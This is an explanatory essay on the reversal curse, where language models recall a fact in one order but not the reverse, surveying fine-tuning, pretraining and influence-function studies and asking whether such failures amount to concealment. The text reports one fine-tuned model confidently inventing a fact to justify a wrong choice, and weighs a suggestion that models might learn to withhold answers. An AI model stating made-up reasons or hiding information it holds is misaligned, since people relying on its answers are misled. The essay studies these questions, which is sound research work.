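# The reversal curse: why language models recall a fact in one direction and not the other, and what that says about honesty

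## What the reversal curse is and why it bears on honesty

The reversal curse is a failure of language models to recall a fact in the opposite order from the one they learned. A model trained on "A is B" can often supply B when given A, but then fail to supply A when given B. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, named the failure and gave its best-known example. They asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, who Tom Cruise's mother was, and it correctly named Mary Lee Pfeiffer. When they asked who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son was, it did not name Tom Cruise. The pair came from a larger test on celebrities and their parents, in which GPT-4 was much better at naming the parent than the child.

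The gap persists in models newer than GPT-4. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, with questions in both directions. Twelve did worse in the reverse direction when they had to answer without thinking, that is, without generating any text before the answer.

The two Tom Cruise questions are about the same fact, and a person who could answer the first could normally answer the second. So a model that answers only one looks odd, and possibly evasive. Whether it is evasive depends on what it has stored, which depends on how training works.

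### How a model comes to hold a fact

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (2025) gives the example of Meta's Llama 3, which has a dictionary of about 128,000 tokens. In Llama 3, "picture" is one token, while "picnic" is two, "pic" and "nic". Given a sequence of tokens, a model computes the probability that each token in its dictionary comes next. To write, it picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the sequence and repeats, a process that *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes as next-token prediction. Most large language models are autoregressive, meaning they are trained to predict each token from the tokens before it.

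A language model's computation passes through layers of simple connected units. The weights are the numbers that set the strength of each connection, and the largest models have hundreds of billions of them. Training adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). The model has no separate list of facts, so whatever it can say about Tom Cruise without help comes from the weights.

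Pretraining is the first and largest stage: developers run the model over billions or trillions of examples, for weeks or months, and the result is a base model. For a text of tokens x₁, x₂, …, x_L, the model's probability for the whole text is a product,

p(x₁ … x_L) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(x_L | x₁ … x_{L−1}),

and training pushes up each factor. Take the sentence "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer". Training raises the probability of "Mary" after "Tom Cruise's mother is", then of "Lee" after that, and so on to the end. At no point does the model have to predict "Tom Cruise" from "Mary Lee Pfeiffer", because by the time her name appears his has already gone by. Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, put the point in terms of conditional probabilities: the sentence directly reinforces B given A,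 and the reverse question calls for A given B. This doesn't rule out that raising the first also raises the second. Whether it does is something to find out by experiment.

In fine-tuning, developers train a pretrained model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) stresses that basic fine-tuning uses the same next-token objective as pretraining. Researchers can therefore use it to put an invented fact into a model with little compute, then test what the model can do with that fact. Developers also use methods that reward wanted outputs and penalise unwanted ones, which can teach a model to decline questions it could have answered.

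A commenter on the forum post announcing Berglund and colleagues' paper objected to the common description of a model as having "read" its training text. The commenter pointed out that the model computed predictions on the text, that this process changed its weights, and that nothing guarantees it remembers the text as a reader would. This correction is useful because much of the surprise at the Tom Cruise case comes from picturing a reader.

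### Forward and reverse questions

A forward question gives the item that came first in the training text and asks for the second. A reverse question does the opposite. If the text said "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer", then "Who is Tom Cruise's mother?" is a forward question. If the text said "Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is Tom Cruise", the same question would be a reverse question, because the labels depend only on the order of the names in the text.

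This is awkward for a commercial model, because outsiders cannot inspect the training text, and a well-known fact may occur in it in both orders. Berglund and colleagues could only conjecture that GPT-4's training data named the celebrity before the parent more often than the other way round. Calderon and colleagues use the order in a Wikipedia article as a proxy for the order in the training text, and call forward questions "direct". In one of their examples, the article mentions the band Oasis before the Boardwalk club, where they played their first gig. "Where did Oasis play their first gig?" is therefore a forward question, and "Which band played their first gig at the Boardwalk?" is a reverse one.

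The name "reversal curse" also covers results of different strengths. In the strict version, a model that has learned "name is description" and is then prompted with the description gives the correct name no higher probability than a random name. A model that answers 80% of forward questions and 70% of reverse ones shows an ordering effect, but it can still recall facts in reverse. Calderon and colleagues, among others, use the name for that milder gap too.

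### When the reverse actually follows

"A is B" is shorthand, and it hides differences between kinds of fact.

Some of these facts are identities. "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*", a fact invented by Berglund and colleagues, says that Hawthorne and the composer are the same person. Identity is symmetric, so "The composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne" follows, as long as exactly one person fits the description. In Bertrand Russell's analysis, as set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "the F is G" means that there is an F, at most one thing is F, and whatever is F is G. The reversal fails if more than one thing can be F. Even if Daphne Barrington is a director, for example, she isn't the only correct answer to "Who is a director?" A description can also fit different people at different times. "The Chancellor of Germany" meant Olaf Scholz only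 while he held the office, though he will always be the ninth Chancellor.

The condition is hard to meet in practice. Berglund and colleagues wrote each invented description to fit only one person. Calderon and colleagues used real facts and discarded any for which a search-assisted model found a question unclear or found more than one answer to it. This left about 2,200 of some 5,000 candidates.

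Other facts are relations with a named inverse. Swapping the names in "Mary Lee Pfeiffer is the mother of Tom Cruise" makes the sentence false unless "mother of" also changes to "child of". Jeon and colleagues write the general pattern as A R B becoming B R⁻¹ A, where R⁻¹ is the inverse relation, and warn that "B is A" is often not a valid inverse. A model that swapped the two sides of every sentence it had learned would make mistakes, which they call over-reversal.

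The inverse can also require information that the original sentence lacks. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, train models on invented families and take "A is the father of B" to imply "B is the son of A", which holds only if B is male. The number of right answers may change too, because a person has one biological mother, but she may have several children. A reverse question about a family can therefore be harder for reasons unrelated to the order of the training text, and researchers have to control for those reasons before attributing the difficulty to order.

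Symmetric relations give the clearest test of the reversal curse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a relation symmetric if whenever x bears it to y, y bears it to x. "Married to" is the standard example. (Zhu and colleagues also count "brother of" as symmetric, but it is so only among males.) If A is married to B, then B is married to A, and the questions "Who is A married to?" and "Who is B married to?" differ only in the name. If a model answers only one correctly, the difference must come from the names and what the model learned about them.

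### Having a fact and producing it

Parametric knowledge is what a model can state from its weights alone, while in-context knowledge is information in the prompt. If a user types "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" and then asks who her son is, the fact the model needs is in the prompt. Berglund and colleagues report that GPT-4 handles this kind of inference without trouble. The reversal curse is the failure to make the same inference from a sentence that the model saw only in training.

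Parametric knowledge comes in grades, which Calderon and colleagues distinguish by what the model has to do. The Oasis fact can illustrate each grade.

- Encoding means that the fact is in the weights, as shown by reproducing it in a setting like the training text. The tester supplies the Wikipedia passage up to the words "the Boardwalk" and the model has to complete it.
- Recall means producing the fact as a free answer. The tester asks which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk, and the model has to come up with "Oasis" unaided.
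- Recognition means picking the right answer from a set. The question is the same, but now Oasis appears among three other plausible bands.

Their scoring distinguishes encoding a fact from knowing it. A model encodes a fact if it passes either of two such passage-based tests. It passes a test when more than half of the gradable responses, out of eight, are correct. It knows the fact only if it passes all four free questions, two forward and two reverse. By that standard, a model that can name Cruise's mother but not Pfeiffer's son may well have encoded the fact but does not know it.

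The encoding test runs only forward, from A in the passage to B, which the model supplies. Passing it shows that the fact is stored in the order of the text, but leaves open whether anything in the weights leads from B back to A. Recognition doesn't fully settle this either, because the options put "Oasis" into the prompt, and a model might choose it by going forward from each band to its first venue. The word "stored" can therefore mislead by suggesting a single entry that the model could look up from either end.

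### The question about honesty

Suppose someone asks a model who Tom Cruise's mother is and gets the right name. In a fresh conversation, they ask who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is, and the model replies that it has no information about him. If a person gave those two answers, we would reasonably suspect them of hiding something, because people seldom fail to recall a fact just because the question is reversed. Berglund and colleagues note that people find it harder to recite the alphabet backwards, but they know of no human ordering effect as stark as the one in their experiments.

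If a model stated a fact a minute ago and doesn't state it now, that is much weaker evidence of hiding than it would be with a person, though the suspicion isn't silly. Berglund and colleagues point out that language models learn to predict what people would write, so a model that had inferred "B is A" might still not "tell us". They also note that OpenAI may have fine-tuned GPT-4 not to reveal information about individuals, and that GPT-4 may have extended this to celebrities' parents. They therefore ran the test on base models from Meta's Llama-1 family, which had no such tuning, and found the same asymmetry. Privacy training is thus unlikely to be the whole explanation, though it could still account for particular refusals.

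Sorting such cases requires clear definitions. The ones used here are only working definitions, because philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether a model has beliefs, and so about whether it can lie.

An error is a wrong answer, or no answer where a right one exists, whatever the cause. A contradiction is a pair of statements that cannot both be true, such as "Tom Cruise is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son" and "Mary Lee Pfeiffer has no son." A speaker who says the first and also says "I don't know who her son is" may sound strange but has not made contradictory statements. A lie is a statement that the speaker believes is false and makes to get the hearer to believe it. Concealment is withholding or misstating information the model has available, because of a learned disposition or aim to keep it from the asker.

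A model can conceal information without making a false statement or having a bad motive. If it could produce a private person's address but declines because its developer trained it to, it conceals the address without lying, and probably for good reason. But the information must be available to the model, and this is the hard part of the definition to check. A name that a model can produce only when asked in one direction is stored somewhere in its weights. If nothing in the reverse question can bring the name out, it isn't available to the model at that point, so the model isn't concealing it.

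## Fine-tuning experiments with invented facts

Outsiders can't inspect GPT-4's training text, so the celebrity questions can only suggest a cause. With invented facts, researchers write every sentence in which the fact occurs, so they control which part comes first and can then ask about it in either direction. Berglund and colleagues built their main experiments this way, and two later groups reused their data, so most of the evidence below concerns the same few dozen imaginary people.

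### Training in one order and asking in the other

Berglund and colleagues had GPT-4 make up pairs of names and descriptions, and assigned the pairs at random to three groups of thirty. In the first group the name always came first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". In the second the description came first, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". In the third, each fact appeared in both orders, in separate documents. The researchers included this third group, which they didn't test the model on, because a model might learn from it that facts tend to appear in both orders and apply this to the other sixty.

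Each fact appeared in thirty paraphrases for each order used, for a total of 3,600 short documents. The team fine-tuned four sizes of OpenAI's GPT-3 on them, from 350 million to 175 billion weights, and repeated the training three times per size. They then asked about each fact in ten phrasings not used in training, and counted an answer as correct only if it matched exactly.

When questions followed the trained order, the largest model gave 96.7% of the names for facts trained with the description first, and 50.0% of the descriptions for facts trained with the name first. The second figure is lower partly because a long description is harder to reproduce word for word. When questions reversed the trained order, the model scored 0.1% on the description-first facts and 0.0% on the name-first ones.

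Zero is lower than chance, since a model that picked one of the thirty possible names at random would be right about 3% of the time. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues repeated the experiment with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025), got a similar near-zero score and found a reason for it. Their fine-tuned model always preferred names that had followed a description in training, whatever description the prompt contained. It had learned which names come after descriptions, and Daphne Barrington's wasn't one of them. A preference that strong could hide a weak link between a description and the correct name, and exact-match scoring would not detect the link.

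Berglund and colleagues had a second measure that could detect it. For each name-first fact, they gave the model the description and recorded the log-probability of the correct name (the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to it), averaged over the ten phrasings. They compared this with the log-probability of a randomly chosen wrong name. Four model sizes with three training runs each gave twelve comparisons. They used two standard statistical tests, one for a difference in averages and one for any difference between the distributions, and neither showed a significant result in any of the twelve. The smallest p-value was 0.07, in a run where the correct name was less probable than the wrong one. With only thirty facts per run, these tests could miss a slight effect, but the averages don't suggest one, since the correct name had the higher average in only one of the twelve runs.

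A negative result is hard to establish, since some untried set-up might produce the missing ability. The team therefore varied the learning rate (how far each update moves the weights) and the batch size (how many examples go into each update), and also tried Meta's Llama-7b. They enlarged the dataset to 40,000 documents, with 100 facts per group and 100 paraphrases of each fact, but trained only the smallest GPT-3 model on it, and only once. That model scored 99.9% on forward questions about description-first facts and 9.8% on forward questions about name-first facts. They attribute the drop to the greater variety of phrasings, which makes an exact match less likely. The model scored 0.0% on reverse questions about both kinds of fact.

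In a smaller variant, the researchers used prompt tuning, which trains a set of numbers placed before the prompt and leaves the model's weights unchanged. They taught Llama-7b thirty versions of the single fact about Daphne Barrington. The model then predicted her name about as well after unrelated descriptions as after her own. Because the name is the same in both conditions, a general rise in its probability would not affect the comparison, so the result suggests a missing link between this description and this name.

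These facts all have the form "A is B", but Berglund and colleagues used instructions instead in their Experiment 3. In one version of the training text, the instruction was to answer a question such as "What was your favorite book as a child?" with "Charlotte's Web". In the other, it was to answer with "Charlotte's Web" when asked that question, so the answer came first. For 1,000 of the 1,100 question-answer pairs, the training data also demonstrated how to follow the instruction by giving the plain question followed by its answer. The test used the other 100. Llama-1 models of three sizes all scored above 80% when the instructions gave the question first, and below 7% when they gave the answer first. Guessing at random among the trained answers would score less than 7%, but a model can do better by giving any trained answer that suits the question's topic, and Berglund and colleagues attribute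 the rest to chance. I find the 1,000 demonstrations hardest to explain away, because they showed exactly how answer-first instructions were meant to work and still didn't help with the other 100 pairs.

### The same fact in the prompt

The most important control in the paper shows that the models can infer "B is A" from "A is B", so an inability to do so doesn't explain their failures on these tests. Berglund and colleagues gave GPT-3 three solved examples, then put a statement in the prompt in one order and asked for it in the other. Every size of GPT-3 scored 100% in both directions except the smallest, which scored 100% in one and 96.67% in the other. A single sentence in the prompt was enough for the models to reverse a fact, which they could not do after ten training passes over thirty paraphrases.

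A model could get full marks on this control by copying the one name that hadn't been used yet, because each prompt contained only the fact in question and the solved examples. Lampinen and colleagues ran a harder version with the whole training set in the prompt. They gave Gemini 1.5 Flash a description and compared the probability it assigned to the right name with those it assigned to three wrong ones. The prompt did not list the four names as options, and chance was 25%. The model's accuracy was nearly perfect with the dataset in the prompt, near zero after fine-tuning on the same sentences, and near chance with neither. The near-chance result suggests that the invented people hadn't leaked into its pretraining data.

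This comparison is clean because the sentences are the same and only their location differs. But in-context knowledge also has limits. In another test, Lampinen and colleagues used a hundred comparisons between nonsense things, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", and asked the model to choose between "glon are less dangerous than femp" and the contradictory "more dangerous". Putting the comparisons in the prompt still worked better than fine-tuning, but by a smaller margin. They suspected that the nonsense words were the reason, so they replaced the celebrity names in the original dataset with nonsense, and performance from the prompt fell considerably. Long prompts full of unfamiliar words seem to be harder for a model to use, though they call this finding preliminary.

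If a model can reverse a fact in its prompt but not one in its weights, one remedy is to have it write out the reversals before training. Lampinen and colleagues did this in two ways. In the first, a language model received one training sentence at a time and was told to write rephrasings and inferences. The instructions included worked examples, such as deriving "zax are shorter than trillips" from "trillips are taller than zax". In the second, the model received the full dataset along with one document from it, and was told to write out what followed from that document given the rest. They then added the generated text to the training data and fine-tuned as before. On the invented celebrities, accuracy on reverse questions rose from near zero to about the level reached with the dataset in the prompt.

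The gain is real and requires no outside facts, but fine-tuning itself is no better at reversing facts. The model inferred the reversed sentences in a prompt, and training then stored them. Because the added text contains these sentences, the questions that used to test reversal now follow the same direction as the training text.

Their last dataset gives a reason to be cautious about generalising from isolated facts. It describes 110 categories of animals and objects, with their properties and relations, modelled on the real world but with nonsense words in place of the real ones. A training document might state that gruds are a type of abmes (the nonsense words for dogs and mammals), and the test would be whether abmes include gruds. Plain fine-tuning produced correct reversals at a rate above chance, though fewer than the other two methods did. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the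 surrounding facts help. A model that has learned "birds include eagles" and "eagles have wings" may get from eagles to birds because it associates both with wings, even though this isn't a logical inference. Most facts about the real world have related facts like these, but the training data links Daphne Barrington only to one film.

### Choosing from four names

All the tests so far required the model to produce the missing name, or at least to give it a high probability unprompted. Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, tested whether the model could recognise the name instead. The zero scores had two possible explanations. The model may be unable to recall the fact backwards, or it may have learned the reversed fact but not produce it, because people seldom write such sentences. A multiple-choice question should help in the second case, since the model no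 longer has to produce the sentence.

They took the name-first and description-first facts from the original dataset, left out the group with both orders, and fine-tuned six chat models with 7 to 13 billion weights. Then they put each question in an open form and with four options, the wrong ones drawn from the same group of facts. These are the results in per cent for Meta's LLaMA2-13B-chat:

| Order in training | Question | Open | Four options |
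|---|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | Forward (gives the name) | 95.6 | 66.8 |
| Name, then description | Reverse (gives the description) | 2.2 | 70.3 |
| Description, then name | Forward (gives the description) | 91.0 | 27.8 |
| Description, then name | Reverse (gives the name) | 5.7 | 25.5 |

The open scores measure how many of the right answer's words appear in the reply, so 2.2 doesn't mean the model answered 2.2% of the questions correctly. The multiple-choice scores are ordinary accuracy, and random guessing would score 25% on average.

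In the second row, the model can't produce Daphne Barrington's name from her film but usually picks her out of four, which is roughly what one would hope for. The third row is very strange because the model names the right person almost every time without help, yet does no better than guessing when it has to choose the right name from four. People normally find recognition easier than recall. The other five models show the same pattern, and so do two models with 70 billion weights.

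Uriah Hawthorne, composer of the underwater symphony "Abyssal Melodies", is one of the description-first people. When Lin and colleagues asked their fine-tuned LLaMA2-13B-chat who composed the symphony, the model named Hawthorne. When they offered Hawthorne and three other names, it chose Leona Hargrove. In another test, they offered Hawthorne, Xavier Pendleton, Aurora Chamberlain and Katrina Shelton, and told the model to write down the most relevant fact it could recall before choosing. It wrote that Pendleton composed the symphony, and chose him on that basis.

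The training data contained no such fact. The model made up a reason and stated it confidently, contradicting an answer it reliably gives to a plainer question. The description fits only one person, so Hawthorne and Pendleton cannot both be right.

Lin and colleagues explain this by a bias towards names, which they call a "thinking bias". When a question about a person contains a name, they propose, the model starts its recall from the name. If it learned Daphne Barrington's fact name-first, this works even for a reverse question, because the model can recall the film from her name among the options and match it to the question. If it learned Hawthorne's fact description-first, it can't recall a description from his name or from the other three. It could have recalled his name from the description alone, but when the options contain names, it starts from those instead.

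On this account, the 70.3% in the second row doesn't show a link from description to name, any more than picking Oasis out of four bands would. Lin and colleagues read the result more generously, as a counterexample to the claim that models fail to grasp the equivalence of A and B. They rightly note that the model isn't just matching words that occurred together, since Hawthorne and his symphony occurred together just as often. But forward recall from the options explains the same scores without any grasp of equivalence. It also fits the near-zero result from Lampinen and colleagues, who also compared four names but kept them out of the prompt, so forward recall had nothing to start from. The two groups used different models, so this comparison is only suggestive.

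To test whether recall starts from the names, Lin and colleagues first counted the grammatical subjects of the facts that models wrote down before choosing an answer. When the question gave a description and the options were names, 70.5% to 97.4% of the recalled facts had a name as their subject, depending on the model and the group of facts. For chat models without fine-tuning that were tested on real celebrities, the share was at least 90.9%.

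These counts are weaker evidence than they look, because they record only how a sentence begins, and English sentences about people usually begin with the person. The accuracy figures from the same test are more informative, but they are mixed. For name-first facts, writing down a fact before answering raised LLaMA2-13B-chat's accuracy from 66.8% to 96.0% when the question contained a single name, but lowered it from 70.3% to 48.9% when there were four names to choose from. We would expect this if the model picks a name before checking which description goes with it. But for description-first facts, accuracy on questions that gave the description rose from 27.8% to 44.0%, even though 89% of the recalled facts still began with a name. If all of those had been guesses, accuracy could not have gone above about 33%. So the description must have some influence on which name the model picks, and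 the bias can't be the whole explanation.

Their second test looked inside the model. In each layer, a model computes attention weights, which set how much each position in the text draws on every earlier position. Several sets of these, called heads, work in parallel. A saliency score estimates how much each such connection matters for the answer:

I = | Σₕ Aₕ ⊙ ∂L/∂Aₕ |

Here Aₕ is the table of attention weights for head h, L is the loss (the measure of error on the answer), and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. A connection scores high if it is strong and a small change in it would change the loss a lot. Lin and colleagues averaged the scores of the connections that run from the tokens of a name to the position where the model outputs its chosen letter, and did the same for descriptions. When a question contained several names or descriptions, they took the highest average.

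In the middle and later layers of LLaMA2-7B and 13B, the names had much higher saliency scores than the descriptions, both for real celebrities and, after fine-tuning, for the invented ones. This is expected when the options are names, because the answer has to depend on the options and the highest of four scores is likely to exceed a single score. Questions that give one name and offer four descriptions provide stronger evidence, because the name still scored higher even though both factors favour the descriptions. Saliency estimates the effect of small changes without making them, so a stricter test would cut the connections from the names and check whether the models' choices changed.

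The source of the bias is less clear. Lin and colleagues found that 76.9% of a sample of English Wikipedia sentences mentioning a person by name had a name as their subject, so the bias may come from pretraining on more text that starts from names. To test whether names work better because they are short, they also invented names as long as the descriptions. The contrast remained, with accuracy on multiple-choice questions between 51.7% and 61.0% for name-first facts and between 23.0% and 28.2% for description-first ones. Book titles worked better than plots in the same way. Additional training didn't remove the bias. The model still scored at chance after twenty passes through the description-first facts instead of three, and training on solved multiple-choice questions about other invented people improved its answers only about those people.

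### Objections and replies

In the forum discussion of their paper, which Berglund and colleagues joined, several commenters objected that many sentences of the form "A is B" cannot be reversed, so a model might be right to be cautious. One added that if a reversed sentence never occurs in the training data, its absence is some evidence against it. The reply was that a cautious model would still give the right name a slightly higher probability, and the experiments found no increase. This seems right to me as far as it goes, and the third group of facts further weakens the objection because those facts did occur in both orders.

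Another commenter pointed to a follow-up experiment that seemed to overcome the reversal curse. Its author had fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on made-up facts about Tom Cruise, and the model could then supply his name from the new descriptions. Berglund and colleagues answered that with only one name in the training data, the model may just have become more likely to say "Tom Cruise" in general. Checking this would require testing the model on descriptions unrelated to him, as they had done with Daphne Barrington in the prompt-tuning test. The commenter also noted that the same method had failed for Uriah Hawthorne.

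Some people doubted that the failure matters. One argued that if people cared who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son was, the question would appear in the training data and models would learn the answer. Berglund and colleagues agreed that this holds for facts many people care about, but not for recent or neglected findings, which a model would need for original scientific work. They also pointed out that a reverse association would be useful even when a relation has no exact inverse, because "A mothered B" still makes it more likely that a sentence about B will mention A.

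One comment, which went unanswered, bears directly on honesty. It argued that someone who heard 20,000 people say that A is B, and never heard anyone say that B is A, might conclude that they weren't supposed to admit that B is A. A model that imitates people could learn to do the same and withhold the name. The experiments weren't designed to rule this out, but they count against it. The training data contained many sentences that go from a description to a name, so it suggested no general rule against them. A rule against particular names should have made those names less probable than random ones, and no run showed a significant drop. And the models that Lin and colleagues trained on name-first facts picked the right name from four options between 65% and 78% of the time, which models that had learned to withhold the names would be unlikely to do.

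The strongest objection concerns fine-tuning itself. A pretrained model has, in effect, already learned that Daphne Barrington is not a notable person, and a few thousand short sentences have to overcome that. One commenter thought Experiment 1 showed the limits of fine-tuning more than those of the model, and predicted that order would matter less, perhaps not at all, if a strong model were pretrained on the same facts. The commenter also suggested adding context, such as a second sentence beginning "She also wrote and directed". Berglund and colleagues replied that such a sentence refers to Barrington after her film, so the text would then contain both orders. They expected the same result from pretraining, and cited their celebrity test and a study that traced which training documents most influence a model's answers.

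Experiments on small invented datasets show that the order in which a fact is stated can alone make the difference between near-perfect recall and none, because nothing else about the facts differed. They can't show how often this happens with facts in pretraining data, which appear among many related facts and in whatever orders people happened to write them. Lampinen and colleagues have shown that related facts weaken the effect, but they left newer reasoning models to future work. To find out whether pretraining avoids the problem, researchers have to train a model from scratch on text whose order they control.

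## Evidence from pretraining

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, ran that experiment by training small models from scratch on biographies of invented people. The models had no earlier training to overcome, and the researchers controlled every sentence about every person.

### Invented biographies

The main dataset describes 100,000 people. Each has a birth date, a birth city, a university, a field of study, an employer and a city of employment, nearly all drawn at random. Each biography opens with the person's name and covers the six attributes in six sentences, each written from one of about fifty templates. Anya Briar Forger, for example, was born on October 2, 1996, grew up in Princeton, studied communications at MIT and worked for Meta.

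Models trained on these biographies can learn to answer forward questions, such as where Forger was born, but only if the text describes each person in varied ways. After pretraining on one biography per person and fine-tuning on sample questions, a model answered 9.7% of forward questions correctly. With five biographies per person, worded differently and with the sentences shuffled, accuracy was above 96%. The results on the varied text matter most, because failing reverse questions is weak evidence of a reversal curse if the model can't answer forward questions either.

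Allen-Zhu and Li call the reverse task inverse search, in which a question gives a person's attributes and asks for the name. The shortest of their ten versions gives only a birth date, which several people may share. The longest gives all six attributes, which in practice fit one person, and its easier form asks only for the first name. With 400 first names, a random guess would be right one time in 400.

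The models trained on everyone's biography but on reverse questions and answers for only half the people, and were tested on the other half. In one set-up, the models saw these questions afterwards, during fine-tuning. In the other, the questions were mixed in from the start and made up half or four-fifths of the training text. Mixing had given accuracy above 85% on forward questions, even with one biography per person. Both set-ups scored near zero on reverse questions about the held-out people, even when the question gave all six attributes and asked for a first name.

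The likely reason is that each answer needs a link specific to one person. Training on questions about the first 50,000 people taught the models how inverse search works and those people's names as answers. But learning to get from October 2, 1996 and Princeton to Forger doesn't help a model get from another date and city to another name. For the second half, the models had only the biographies, where the name always came first.

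Withholding is also an unlikely explanation in this set-up, because the models' training did not teach them to protect privacy and included many thousands of questions where the right response was to give the name.

Accuracy improved only when Allen-Zhu and Li rewrote the biographies to put some attributes before the name. One version begins with the birth date of "the person" and gives the name in the second sentence. Another gives the name at the end. They point out that the questions then follow the order of the text, so they no longer test inverse search.

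A further version put the full name at the start of every sentence and shuffled the sentences. Forger's name often came after her birth date as well as before it, yet reverse accuracy stayed near zero. Presumably the model could predict each later mention by copying the name from the first sentence, without learning to link the date to the name. If so, a text helps the model recall a name from its attributes only when the attributes come before the *first* mention of the name. Berglund and colleagues had told a critic that a second sentence beginning "She also wrote and directed" would put both orders into the text. This result suggests such a sentence would help very little.

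The outcome was the same with up to five million people, with models about 5.5 times the size of the smallest GPT-2, and with scaled-down versions of the Llama and Mistral designs. Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that generative language models "cannot perform inverse knowledge search, period", which goes further than their evidence. Their models are far smaller than commercial ones. Because they assigned attributes at random, their data also lacks the kind of related facts that seemed to help in one of the experiments by Lampinen and colleagues. GPT-5 answered 74% of reverse questions and 82.9% of forward ones in the test by Calderon and colleagues, though its training text may well have stated many of those facts in both orders. But when isolated facts always appear in one order, models fail to recall them in reverse after pretraining, just as they do after fine-tuning.

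A model might fail to reverse a relation with a named inverse, such as "father of" and "son of", because it never learned how the two words correspond. The biographies don't test such relations. To distinguish this explanation from the effect of order, Zhu and colleagues trained models on invented families. Forward and reverse accuracy were nearly identical when the training text contained both orders, so the researchers attribute reversal failures to order rather than to difficulty with inverse relations.

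### The sentence before

Allen-Zhu and Li also tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in the summer of 2023. They took 2,873 pairs of consecutive sentences from *Pride and Prejudice*, gave GPT-4 one sentence of each pair and asked for the other. A novel has a fixed order, so they knew which sentence came first in training, whereas researchers have to guess the order for facts about celebrities. GPT-4 produced the next sentence 65.9% of the time and the preceding one 0.8% of the time.

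Most people would also struggle to say which sentence came before a given one, so this test alone doesn't show a weakness specific to language models. Allen-Zhu and Li therefore added a test that people find easy. They hid one character in each of 2,244 common four-character Chinese idioms and asked the GPT models to supply it. They estimate that someone with a middle-school education in China could supply the first character over 80% of the time, but the models had great difficulty with it.

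Bible verses were an exception. When asked for the verse before a given one, GPT-4 could write down the given verse's number, subtract one and then recite the verse with the new number. Verse numbers appear both before and after the text of a verse in the many copies online, so the model has learned to go from text to number and from number to text. Thinking through these steps lets it find the earlier verse without a direct link back from the later one.

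Allen-Zhu and Li treat all these tests as illustrations, because they couldn't inspect the models' training text.

### Tracing an answer to its training texts

In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) estimated how individual training sentences affect models of up to 52 billion weights that had trained on ordinary text. They relied on estimates because retraining a large model to measure the effect of each sentence would be far too expensive. Berglund and colleagues cited this study when critics blamed fine-tuning for the reversal curse.

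An influence function estimates how a model's output would change if one more text joined its training data. The calculation has four steps.

1. Choose a prompt and a completion, such as "The first President of the United States was" and "George Washington". Let f be the log-probability that the model assigns to the completion.
2. Take a candidate training text z and compute the gradient of the model's loss on it, ∇L(z, θ), where θ stands for the weights. The gradient points in the direction that raises the loss fastest, so training on z would push the weights the opposite way.
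3. Correct this push for the rest of the training data. A matrix H, the Hessian, describes how sharply the total loss curves in each direction. Multiplying by its inverse shrinks the push in directions where a small move would quickly spoil what the model learned from other texts.
4. Work out how much the corrected push would change f.

Together these give

I(z) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ).

A high positive score means that adding z would make the completion more probable. For a model with 52 billion weights, H would have 52 billion rows and columns, which is too large to compute directly. Grosse and colleagues therefore used an approximation that handles each layer separately and leaves out the weights that compute attention.

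The texts with the most influence on the George Washington completion consistently contained a phrase like "first President of the United States" before his name. In the larger models, the wording varied much more, but the order stayed the same.

Real texts differ in many ways besides order, so the team also wrote their own texts and scored them without training on them. One query had the prompt "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was" and the completion "Zorald Pfaff", an invented name. Rewordings that kept the meaning and put Pfaff's name last all scored high. Removing his name brought the score close to zero, and changing the meaning lowered it.

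Putting the name first, as in "Zorald Pfaff was the first President of the Republic of Astrobia", also lowered the score considerably, though not to zero. When Grosse and colleagues then deleted the mention of the presidency from this sentence, the score hardly changed. The remaining influence therefore came from the name's appearance, which makes "Zorald Pfaff" a little more probable after any prompt. A second query, about an invented substance called gleem and its ingredients, showed the same pattern.

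Order also mattered for translation, where the model has to learn a skill as well as facts. The query was an English paragraph followed by its Mandarin translation. Of the hundred most influential training texts, most also had English first. Grosse and colleagues report that reversing the language order in these texts reduced their influence by a factor of at least ten.

The one example printed in full shows a smaller drop, from 0.116 to 0.030, roughly a factor of four. The Mandarin sentences alone scored 0.020, presumably because any Mandarin text makes Mandarin output more probable. Subtracting that from both scores leaves 0.096 for English followed by Mandarin and 0.010 for the opposite order, which does come to about a factor of ten.

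These results extend the ordering effect to much larger models and to ordinary pretraining text, but they don't fully answer the objection about fine-tuning. The scores describe the effect of a small adjustment to a model that has finished pretraining, which is closer to a small step of fine-tuning than to the whole of pretraining. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that a model might learn to generalise across word orders during training in ways their method can't detect. Earlier work had also found that influence functions predict the results of retraining poorly, and outsiders can't repeat the analysis on Anthropic's private models.

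A text can score high without stating the fact in question. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) traced the answers of a model with 8 billion weights through more than 160 billion tokens and found a mismatch between the texts that influenced an answer and those that supported it. Some influential texts only made a common name or a type of relation more familiar. The mismatch shrank as models and training data grew. It matters less for the Astrobia test because that test compared sentences with and without each part of the fact.

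### Frequent and rare names in an open corpus

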